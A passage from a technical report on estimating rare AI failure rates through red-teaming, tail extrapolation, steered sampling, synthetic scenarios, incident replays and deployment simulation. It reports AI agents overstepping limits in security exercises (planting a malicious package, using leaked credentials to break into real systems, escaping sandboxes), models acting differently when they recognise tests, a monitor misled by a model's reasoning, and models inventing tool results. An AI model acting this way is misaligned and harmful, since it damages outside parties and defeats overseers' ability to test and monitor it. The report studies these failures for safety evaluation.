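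Finally, the tested version may lack safeguards that customers would have. Dziemian and colleagues turned off extended reasoning in most models to make the comparison fairer. When they later tested Kimi K2 on a set of successful attacks, it failed 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without. The payment agent in *APort Vault* had a separate layer that authorised payments. The researchers later replayed the attacks without that layer, which tested the model alone rather than the full system a customer would use.

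### How success depends on the number of tries

If each try has a chance *p* of success and the tries are independent, all *k* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

An attack with a 0.1% chance per try has a 63% chance of working at least once in 1,000 tries.

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
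| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A success rate means little without the number of tries. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, analysed the 2025 contest, in which nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) led to a policy violation. Zou and colleagues also ran a selected subset of the attacks and counted how many of the targeted behaviours each model showed. One try produced 20% to 60% of the behaviours, and ten tries produced nearly all of them in most models.

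The formula can mislead if *p* is an average over very different prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose its most likely next word. When it instead generated 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful reply. If every request had a 1.6% chance of a harmful reply each time, practically all of them would have drawn one within 1,000 replies, so the chance must vary enormously between requests.

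Sampling more replies can change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until the researchers had sampled about 1,000 replies per request, and less safe after that.

The judge's mistakes also accumulate. If a judge wrongly labels one harmless reply in 10,000 as harmful, then after 10,000 replies to each request, it will have flagged at least one reply for 63% of the requests that never draw a harmful reply.

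### Reweighting to real use

To estimate a real failure rate from a test, an evaluator can divide the prompts into kinds, measure how often each kind fails, and weight it by its share of real use:

real failure rate = sum over all kinds of (share of real prompts × failure rate)

Suppose half the test prompts are a hostile type that makes up 1 in 100,000 real prompts, and the model fails on 20% of prompts of this type. These failures add 10 percentage points to the test's failure rate (0.5 × 20%) but only 2 per million to the real rate (0.00001 × 20%).

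After reweighting, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the ordinary prompts. If the test included 500 of them and none failed, the rule of three still allows a failure rate of up to 0.6%, or 6,000 per million. That is 3,000 times what the hostile prompts contribute. Even a large red-teaming exercise may therefore provide almost no information about the total number of failures in real use.

The weights are seldom known. Outsiders can't see the logs, and when a company counts hostile prompts with a classifier, false alarms can far outnumber real cases, as with the bank's detector. The right weight can also change within days if someone publishes an attack and others copy it.

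Even when hostile prompts are weighted correctly, the estimated failure rate will be too high if the testers are more skilled than real users. If testers' hostile prompts cause failures 20% of the time and real users' hostile prompts do so 1% of the time, the reweighted estimate is 20 times the true rate. OpenAI has compared how well adversarially selected prompts and replays of real conversations predict failures in use.

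### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone queries

Reweighting can't produce an estimate for prompts that never failed in the test. But a language model generates text partly at random, so a prompt that drew a safe reply may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing a harmful one. Researchers have developed several ways to estimate such small probabilities without sampling millions of replies.

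Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of failure for each query in a small test set and keep the ten highest estimates. They convert each estimate *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. They extend the line to predict the highest chance of failure for any query in a much larger set.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of failing, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The line then predicts a chance of about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

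To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some misses were so large that the average error was a factor of about 50. In 34% of cases the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake.

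In most of these checks, the researchers calculated the chance of one specific harmful answer from the model's word probabilities instead of counting harmful replies. This takes much less compute but misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller test with sampled replies and 10,000 queries, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would produce a harmful reply more than half the time.

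The method assumes that the test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. If the bank tests its agent with questions written by lawyers, the line predicts the worst question a larger group of lawyers would write, but a confused customer may phrase things in ways no lawyer would.

### Sampling from a steered model

Angell and colleagues make failures more common, then correct for this. They calculate the average difference between a model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, and add it to that activity while the model writes to steer it towards harmful replies. They use a tenth of the queries to choose how strongly to steer, because a model that differs too much from the original gives unreliable estimates.

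They then sample replies from the steered model, and a judge labels each one. Every harmful reply receives a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one:

estimated chance = (sum of the weights of the harmful replies) / (number of replies)

Suppose 200 of 500 steered replies are harmful, and each harmful reply is 4,000 times as likely under the steered model as under the original. Each then counts as 1/4,000 of a failure, so the original model's estimated failure rate is 200 / (500 × 4,000), or 1 in 10,000. Finding one failure by ordinary sampling would take 10,000 replies on average.

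Angell and colleagues checked their method by brute force, using 10,000 ordinary replies to each of the 313 harmful requests. Estimates from 1,000 steered replies generally agreed with the results. But the comparison left out requests for which the 10,000 replies contained no failure, where the method would be most useful. One published estimate is 5 in a trillion, or about one failure in 200 billion ordinary replies.

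Small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful reply. The researchers had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning the same. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's chance of a harmful reply was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewrite. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk when thousands of customers ask the same question in their own words.

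Angell and colleagues also found that the estimates for 30% of the rewrites predicted the worst results among the other 70% well. This was a fairly easy test, because a random split usually puts rewrites of the same request in both groups.

Steering can also miss some forms of a failure. Xun and colleagues tested steering and other methods against their billion labelled responses from a small model. No method was both efficient and faithful to the failures the model produces on its own, and whether steering worked depended mainly on the behaviour. If a steered model almost never produces one common form of a failure, most estimates based on that model will be too low.

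Calculating the weights requires access to the model's internals, so a bank that rents a closed model from an AI company can't do it.

### Estimating rare failures in closed models

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only to send prompts and read the replies. Their method, RareTrap, works towards a rare failure in stages:

1. Draw a set of random numbers and convert it into a prompt of about 40 word fragments, using the vocabulary of a small separate model. Do this 1,000 times.
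2. Send the prompts to the tested model and score how severe each reply is.
3. Keep the most severe tenth. Make small random changes to the numbers behind those prompts, and accept only changes whose replies remain at least that severe, until there are 1,000 prompts again.
4. Repeat until at least a tenth of the replies reach the target severity, then multiply the shares from all the stages.

One target was a reply of at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing power. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a high reasoning setting, the longest tenth of the first 1,000 replies had at least 878 tokens. The cut-offs for the longest tenth of the next two sets were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the final set reached 20,000. The estimated probability of a reply that long is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This estimate used 3,700 replies, and the same number of ordinary replies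 would have contained only about one of that length.

Eshra and colleagues ran RareTrap five times in each of four cases and compared the results with direct sampling. In all four cases, RareTrap's average estimate fell within the 95% confidence interval from direct sampling. They make no claim about its accuracy for failures much rarer than those they checked.

The choice of prompts affects the results even more than it does with the other methods. When the researchers generated prompts from the vocabulary of Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B, 54.5% of that model's replies reached 20,000 tokens, compared with 0.93% when the prompts were based on another small model's vocabulary. Across all their tests, changing the source vocabulary moved estimates by up to a factor of 100. The prompts also don't resemble what customers write, and a safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude.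 Eshra and colleagues present their figures as a way to compare models on the same prompts, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

RareTrap also needs failures that come in degrees, as with overlong replies, where a 1,000-token reply is a step towards a 20,000-token one. The bank's agent either denies a customer's right or doesn't. Xun and colleagues argue that most unwanted behaviours are all-or-nothing in this way, so a method often has no partial failures to guide its search until it finds the first full one.

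## Synthetic scenarios and replayed conversations

An evaluator who can't find enough violations can create some. Writing cases from a rule is the easiest method, but it is the least like real use. Rebuilding a known incident is more realistic, and having a new model continue real conversations is more realistic still.

### Writing cases from a rule

Suppose the invented bank wants to test a program that detects when its AI agent denies a customer's legal right, but it has found only ten real examples. It could write 200 more as follows:

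1. List the situations that the rule covers, such as disputed card payments, cancelled contracts and unauthorised transfers.
2. Choose the facts of each case, including the country, the date and the time since the payment. A lawyer records whether the customer has the right on those facts.
3. Vary details that don't affect the label, such as whether the customer argues, thanks the agent or changes the subject.
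4. Have a language model write the conversation, with the agent's false statement in a chosen message.
5. Make a harmless copy by changing only the facts that decide the label. If the agent wrongly says that a deadline has passed, move the payment back a year so that the statement is true.
6. Show both versions to lawyers who don't know the intended labels, and drop any case where their answer differs from the intended one.

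The evaluator knows the label in advance because they built the case around a violation. The lawyers' check is still needed because a language model may not follow its instructions. If 10% of the supposed violations turn out to be harmless, a perfect detector will appear to miss one violation in ten. The harmless copies help identify detectors that react only to the agent's tone, since those detectors can't tell the two versions apart.

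To test the agent itself, the evaluator writes only the customer's messages and lets the agent answer. The lawyer's note establishes the right answer, but somebody still has to check what the agent said. Software can do much of this work. Bloom, a tool that Eshra and colleagues describe, generates scenarios for a specified behaviour and measures how often and how severely a model shows it. The result is a share of generated scenarios, so it doesn't estimate how often customers would encounter the failure.

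### The author's idea of a violation

The main advantage of written cases is that their labels are complete. Money laundering is an example of a harm for which real data lacks this advantage, because much laundering goes undetected. Banks also keep their records confidential. In *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models*, Altman, Blanuša and colleagues (2023) describe a program they built to generate artificial transactions, some of them laundering, and calibrated to match real ones as closely as possible. They argue that such data can be better than real data for comparing detectors. In real records, undiscovered laundering is labeled as legitimate, so a detector that correctly flags it is scored as raising a false alarm.

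Synthetic cases contain only what their author thought to include. *Hybrid Data can Enhance the Utility of Synthetic Data* (2025) questions whether synthetic transactions capture the complexity of real financial systems. For example, a JP Morgan dataset doesn't record whether a customer paid online, in person or through an app, so a detector trained on it can't learn any pattern that depends on how the customer paid.

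The same problem can make the bank's detector look better than it is. Suppose 80% of the written violations contain a blunt denial, such as "you have no right to dispute this", but only 30% of real ones do. The rest in both groups are subtler, such as a remark that the payment is final. If the detector catches 95% of blunt denials and 40% of subtle ones, its sensitivity is 84% on the written violations and about 57% on the real ones.

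An author can also overlook a whole type of situation. Anthropic says it did not anticipate the 2026 break-ins in its pre-release testing. It had never tried a security exercise that both mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and lacked an intended solution within the permitted limits.

An evaluator can test how realistic an artificial example is by showing it to a judge alongside a real one, in random order, and asking which is real. A judge who is right only half the time is doing no better than guessing. Williams and colleagues ran this test on OpenAI's coding agents, which constantly use outside tools such as file systems and web services. They replayed the agents' work, using one language model to simulate the tools' responses and a second to try to pick out the real run.

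At first, the judge mistook the artificial run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then let the model that invented the responses use the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The share rose to 49.5%, almost exactly what chance would produce. A different judge might still notice differences, because the researchers had tuned their simulator against this judge over eight rounds.

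Passing such a test also doesn't make a set of cases representative, because a conversation that looks real can still describe something that almost never happens.

### Replaying a known incident

A known incident provides a scenario that has already led to a failure. In the most serious of the 2026 break-ins, Claude Mythos 5 was doing an exercise to find secret text on a fictional company's computer. It published a malicious package on PyPI, a public site from which programmers install software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of those systems leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

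Anthropic first studied the incidents by replaying parts of the original transcripts. Its researchers cut a transcript off at a chosen point, let a model decide what to do next and repeated this many times. This can show whether an outcome was typical. In one incident, an internal research model had stopped its attack after realising that its target was real. When the researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped only about 5% of the time, so it was probably luck that it stopped in the original incident.

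Researchers can also change one detail of a conversation and see whether the behaviour changes. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. In replays, it accessed the company's system about 69% of the time. A record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed this (67%). A notice that access was not permitted cut the share to 23%, and most of those cases involved only harmless reading of pages. A firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real but wrongly treated access as permitted.

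A weakness of replays is that the model inherits everything that happened before the cut. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the transcript ended with a reminder of the exercise's limits, but only 40% of the time when three of its own steps followed the reminder.

Comparisons between models also depend on which model's transcript they continue. Claude Opus 5, a newer model, always declined to continue when it took over from Mythos 5 at the chosen point, but almost never did when it took over from the internal research model.

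### Rebuilding an incident from the start

To avoid inherited context, Anthropic also rebuilt the incidents as new exercises. An AI auditor simulated the internet and the people on it, and the exercise could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits. The researchers counted how often a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. They also built coding tasks, unrelated to security, that a model could not finish without testing its restricted environment or breaking out of it.

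| Claude model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempt to break out in the coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In the security exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5, but no better than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7. In the coding tasks, the two newer models did better than all the older ones. A single rebuilt incident is therefore a poor basis for ranking models.

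The auditor tried to provoke harmful actions, and Anthropic doesn't know how often an impossible task or unclear permission arises in practice, so the percentages don't estimate risk in ordinary use. In the terms of the SORT question, Anthropic has measured the risk event but not the exposure.

When nothing goes wrong in a rebuilt case, the scenario may be unable to provoke the failure. Anthropic also recreated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, and none of its eight production models carried it out. A ninth model, which Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that rewarded cheating, did so in 38% of runs. The scenario could therefore expose a model inclined to attack, though a model might still behave differently in the longer and messier original.

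### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes the rebuilt incidents hard to interpret. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

These results could mean that the models would have behaved well on the real internet, but only if they recognised it as real. Mythos 5 failed to do so in the original incident, repeatedly describing real websites as part of a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said the systems were real in only about 1% of its steps.

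A model's stated belief may also have little effect on what it does. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when told directly that it had reached the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

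These statements can mislead a detector too. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the original transcript because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

More often, researchers worry that models behave better when they recognise a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers suppressed features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that are associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then said less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more.

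Other experiments have found weaker effects. In work cited by *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Knecht and colleagues added or removed remarks about being tested in the reasoning of open-weight models (models that anyone can download), which had at most a small effect on the models' answers. But a model may still recognize a test after such a remark is removed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that evaluation awareness was detectable in the internal activity of six open-weight models but only partially expressed in their output.

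Tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations and agent runs as real use or tests. It labelled 98.9–100% of the items in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Tests were often recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions.

For example, suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests. If it misbehaves 1% of the time when it thinks it is being tested and 30% of the time otherwise, tests will show a failure rate of about 1%, while the real rate is about 29%. A model that considers harm acceptable in a simulation might instead misbehave 30% of the time when it thinks it is being tested and 1% otherwise. Tests would then show a rate of about 30%, while the real rate would be about 2.5%. An evaluator who doesn't know which case applies can't correct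 the result.

The example probably exaggerates the problem, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted. In two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% of samples from one group and 26.8% from the other. Both rates were still far above the 0.018% in real conversations.

### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues avoid most of these cues by starting from real conversations. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

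1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model, and remove identifying information. Keep each conversation up to the sampled message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued.
4. Use an automated grader to measure how often each known kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
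5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

The method generates only one reply from the new model, so it doesn't show how users would respond. In preliminary experiments, generating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, about the same as for real conversations, so replaying seemed to give the model few additional clues that it was in a test. A commenter on a forum post by Williams and colleagues says that both kinds of conversation can still make a model suspicious when a tool returns an error or a file has unexpectedly changed.

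The researchers applied the method to four successive versions of GPT-5, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 20 categories they tracked, eleven concern forbidden or harmful content, such as hate, help with violent crime, and encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine concern misaligned behaviour, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to have finished a task. One of these nine is evaluation awareness.

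For the main trial, the researchers used conversations with GPT-5.2 to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.4. They registered a first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. The final forecasts were therefore blind to the results but not made entirely in advance. The forecasts for the two earlier releases were retrospective.

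### How well the forecasts did

The table shows some of the better and worse forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 observed | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating things as fact that its reasoning says are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
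| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, GPT-5.4 misrepresented its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2 had, and the simulation predicted this increase almost exactly.

The simulation did worst on calculator hacking (last row), in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. It underestimated the rate by a factor of 21. Assuming the rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

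Across all three releases, the typical forecast was much better than that, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. The forecasts and the observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, mostly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the previous model's rates alone have a correlation of about 0.87 with the observed rates.

Assuming no change is therefore a strong baseline, and deployment simulation did not beat it overall. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Calculator hacking accounts for most of that difference.

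The simulation beat the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Part of this difference is inevitable, because assuming no change works best when rates change little. A developer also can't know before a release which categories' rates will change that much, so it can't use the forecasts only for those categories.

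### Comparison with adversarially selected prompts

Williams and colleagues also compared their method with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These prompts cover only nine of the categories, so the three releases allow 27 predictions of whether a rate would rise or fall.

| Actual change in the rate | Cases | Deployment simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
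|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |
| All | 27 | 20 (74%) | 16 (59%) |

The simulation did better than the prompts only on larger changes, which matter most when deciding whether to release a model. But this result rests on only 13 cases, and only four of them come from the blind forecast for GPT-5.4. The simulation got all four right, and the prompts got two right.

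Three of the prompts' six errors in the top row are about extremism. No model had failed any extremism prompt, so the test showed a tie. Without those three cases, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the prompts score 7 out of 10. A tie is still a real weakness of the prompts, since the observed rate of extremist content changed each time. An evaluator can't use a fixed set of prompts to tell models apart once the models stop failing it.

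To get rates from the prompts, the researchers fitted a line for each category through the results for three earlier models. The simulation's estimates for GPT-5.4 were more accurate than these in six of the nine categories. This result is tentative, because three points are a weak basis for a forecast and the researchers corrected an error in the calculation after seeing the outcomes. In the original forecasts, made before the release, the simulation's advantage was not statistically significant.

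### Where the errors come from

A forecast can go wrong because people use the new model differently, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions the model actually runs in. To separate these two causes, the researchers also replayed conversations that users had with GPT-5.4 itself.

Suppose the bank does the same with a new version of its agent. Replaying old conversations gives 4 violations per 100,000, replaying new conversations gives 6, and the real rate is 12. The first two figures come from the same simulation, so the change in conversations accounts for a factor of 1.5. The last two involve the same kind of conversations, so the simulation's lack of realism accounts for a factor of 2. These multiply to give the full error, a factor of 3. If the real rate had been 4, the two errors would have cancelled out, and the forecast would have matched the real rate despite both.

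For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the simulation. If the simulation had been perfectly realistic, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a mismatch between the software they used to generate replies and the software ChatGPT uses, which they have since fixed. If they are right, future forecasts should have fewer large errors.

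Changes in the conversations may be harder to deal with. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, though OpenAI was also updating its instructions to the models during that time. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period and now think that using only the latest ones might have worked better.

### What the simulation leaves out

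The ChatGPT forecasts don't cover all of OpenAI's traffic. The researchers excluded temporary chats, business accounts, the API, OpenAI's coding product, its own employees, any conversation with an attached file, and people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

The method also doesn't work for rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Discovering a new kind of misbehaviour takes more cases than measuring a known one. The researchers assumed that their search would find anything that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. A behaviour would have to average 20 cases in a sample that size, or about 3 per 100,000 conversations, to be almost certain of appearing at least ten times.

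Their search found nothing new in GPT-5.4, but the assumption behind it is largely untested. The only direct evidence for it is that the search would have found calculator hacking, a fairly common behaviour, before the release of GPT-5.1. Sampling methods designed for rare events might help find rarer failures, but not those that depend on a new feature absent from old conversations.

The forecast and the observed rate also both depend on the same grader. If the grader misses half of all violations before and after release, the two rates can match perfectly while both are half the true rate. False alarms can also hide a bad forecast. Suppose the true rate is 2 per 100,000 in the simulation and 10 per 100,000 in reality, and the grader adds 20 false alarms per 100,000 to each. The measured rates are then about 22 and 30, so the forecast looks too low by a factor of about 1.4 when it is actually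 too low by a factor of 5.

Replaying conversations would give the bank new cases, but the bank still wouldn't know which are violations. Most of the detector's alarms would be false, as they are in the bank's logs, so the bank's lawyers would still have to read the flagged replies.

### Replaying the work of agents

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their actions change files and websites. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used simulated tools to replay about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. When they replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4, the misbehaviour rates were similar to the real ones.

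OpenAI has since used this approach for a newer model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it writes there. If the graders relied on that reasoning, as they did for misaligned behaviour in the earlier study, some of the drop could come from Astra revealing less. But Astra also broke fewer safety and security restrictions in OpenAI's other tests, which makes a real improvement more likely.

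### Using public conversations

Outside evaluators can replay public conversations, though not a company's private ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 by users who agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply for 100,000 of these conversations.

Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough for a rough comparison, but too unreliable for comparing models with similar rates of misbehavior.

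Outside evaluators also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant.

WildChat may work less well for other companies' models, since all its conversations took place on ChatGPT. It also predates most agents, so it can't show how a model would behave with today's tools.

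## Labelling, correcting and combining the sources

Only a company's own logs can serve all four uses of a reference set, and most evaluators can't see them. The table compares what the other sources offer.

| Source | What a positive label proves | What absence proves | Exposure data | Delay | Main direction of bias | Suitable uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement and court records | An allegation, a settlement or a finding, depending on the stage | Nothing | Rarely any | Years | Towards large, provable cases | Checking coverage; testing a detector on well-documented cases |
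| Complaints | Somebody believed that the system wronged them | Very little | None | Until the victim notices, then days or weeks | Towards victims who notice and object | Checking coverage; testing a detector, once someone has checked each case |
| Mandatory reports | The company learned of an event or allegation that met the legal definition | Little, unless the company detects every such event | Usually none | Days after the company finds out | Towards companies that detect more | Checking coverage; estimating rates of severe events if exposure is available elsewhere |
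| Incident repositories | A public source described the event | Nothing | None | Days to years | Towards dramatic cases and famous companies | Checking coverage |
| Company logs | The system produced the violation, though not that harm followed | An upper limit on the rate, if the sample was random and the reviewers alert | Complete, if the company kept everything | As long as the search takes | Upwards from false alarms, downwards from missed cases | All four |
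| Red-team results | This version can fail | These testers did not make it fail | Attempts, not real use | None | Towards failures that testers look for | Checking coverage; comparing versions |
| Synthetic scenarios | The system or detector fails on a case whose label the author chose | Nothing about situations the author overlooked | None | None | Towards the author's idea of a violation | Testing a detector; checking coverage; comparing versions |
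| Replayed conversations | A new model misbehaves in a real context, if the grader is right | An upper limit on the rate, except for very rare failures | Yes, for the conversations included | None | Either way | Estimating rates; comparing versions |

An evaluator who wants to combine these sources first has to label their cases in the same way.

### Labelling the cases

The evaluator at the invented bank starts with written criteria, which cover borderline cases and how much evidence a label needs. Two people try the criteria on a few dozen cases and rewrite whatever confused them. They then label the rest without seeing each other's answers. Before they discuss any disagreements, the evaluator measures how often their labels agree.

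Simple percentages make agreement on rare events look better than it is. If two lawyers each flag a random 1% of conversations, they will agree on 98% of all conversations by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two lawyers would score 0, and perfect agreement would score 1. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also works with more than two coders.

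*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* reports how well two coders agreed when they independently labelled child-related AI incidents. On a random sample of 150, alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode (what went wrong). Kappa was 0.58 for the "worst-case" flag, which marks incidents where harm was plausible but unconfirmed. By Krippendorff's convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones, so even conclusions about the category of harm are tentative. The coders had most trouble separating breaches of social norms from breaches of regulations, and improper use from malicious use. They agreed more about what happened to a child than about why it happened, which is a good reason to label the event, the harm and the cause separately.

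Agreement between coders is informative only if they work independently. A second reviewer checked all 487 records in *The Agent Incident Registry* but could see the first reviewer's labels, so the registry reports no agreement figure. Even independent coders can agree and be wrong, for example if two lawyers misread a regulation in the same way.

A language model can do some of the labelling, but its answers need the same check. Mengesha and colleagues compared their model's matches with those of a human panel on two questions. The model differed from people no more than people differed from one another, though the researchers say the test was too small to show that the model and the panel are equivalent. Allmendinger and colleagues list misreadings by language models among the limitations of their study. An evaluator should avoid using the same model to label the reference set and to detect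 violations, because its mistakes would then count as correct answers.

Coders need an "unknown" label for cases with no clear answer. Public reports did not support any category of individual harm for 112 of the 1,331 child-related incidents. The researchers kept these in the dataset but left them out of the harm counts. In the Agent Incident Registry, the sources for 390 of the 487 records don't show whether a safeguard worked. If coders had entered "no safeguard" for all 390, the registry would have seemed to show that agents usually run unprotected.

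Deleting the records of confirmed harmless cases makes those cases impossible to distinguish from unknown ones. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) gives the example of doctors who test both ill and healthy patients but store only the positive results. Anyone who reads the files can't tell a healthy patient from an untested one. A bank that deletes rejected complaints creates the same problem.

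The date of an event and the date of its discovery belong in separate fields. The child-incident dataset has only one date field, described in its codebook as the year in which an incident "occurred or was publicly reported". An event from 2019 that became public in 2024 could appear under either year.

### Unrecorded cases are unknown

Suppose a detector flags 100 conversations and 30 of them match known violations. Treating the other 70 as harmless gives a precision, the share of flags that are correct, of 30%. But if only a third of violations ever reach the records, the 30 matches imply about 90 real violations among the flags:

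precision = share of flags that match records / share of violations recorded = 0.30 / 0.33 ≈ 90%

An evaluator who counts unrecorded cases as negatives would therefore reject an excellent detector. Researchers call such data positive-unlabelled because it contains known positives and many unlabelled cases.

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, worked out the correction for individual cases. They train a model to tell recorded violations from everything else, so its output is the chance that a case is recorded. If every violation has the same chance *c* of being recorded, then:

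chance that a case is a violation = chance that it is recorded / *c*

With *c* at one third, a conversation that the model gives a 20% chance of being recorded has a 60% chance of being a violation. Elkan and Noto estimate *c* by averaging the model's output over known violations that it did not train on. This estimate is accurate only if violations are easy to recognise. Otherwise the average is too low, and the correction overestimates the number of violations.

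The assumption that *c* is the same for every violation is a larger problem. It fails for enforcement data because regulators prefer large cases they can prove. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, observe that most positive-unlabelled data have such biases, for instance because the recorded cases were easier to obtain or more obviously positive.

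In the detector example, the same bias would mean that the flagged violations are more likely to be on record than the rest. If 60% of them are recorded instead of a third, the 30 matches imply only 50 real violations, and precision is 50% instead of 90%. The records alone can't distinguish between these two cases and show only that precision is at least 30%.

### Weighting recorded cases

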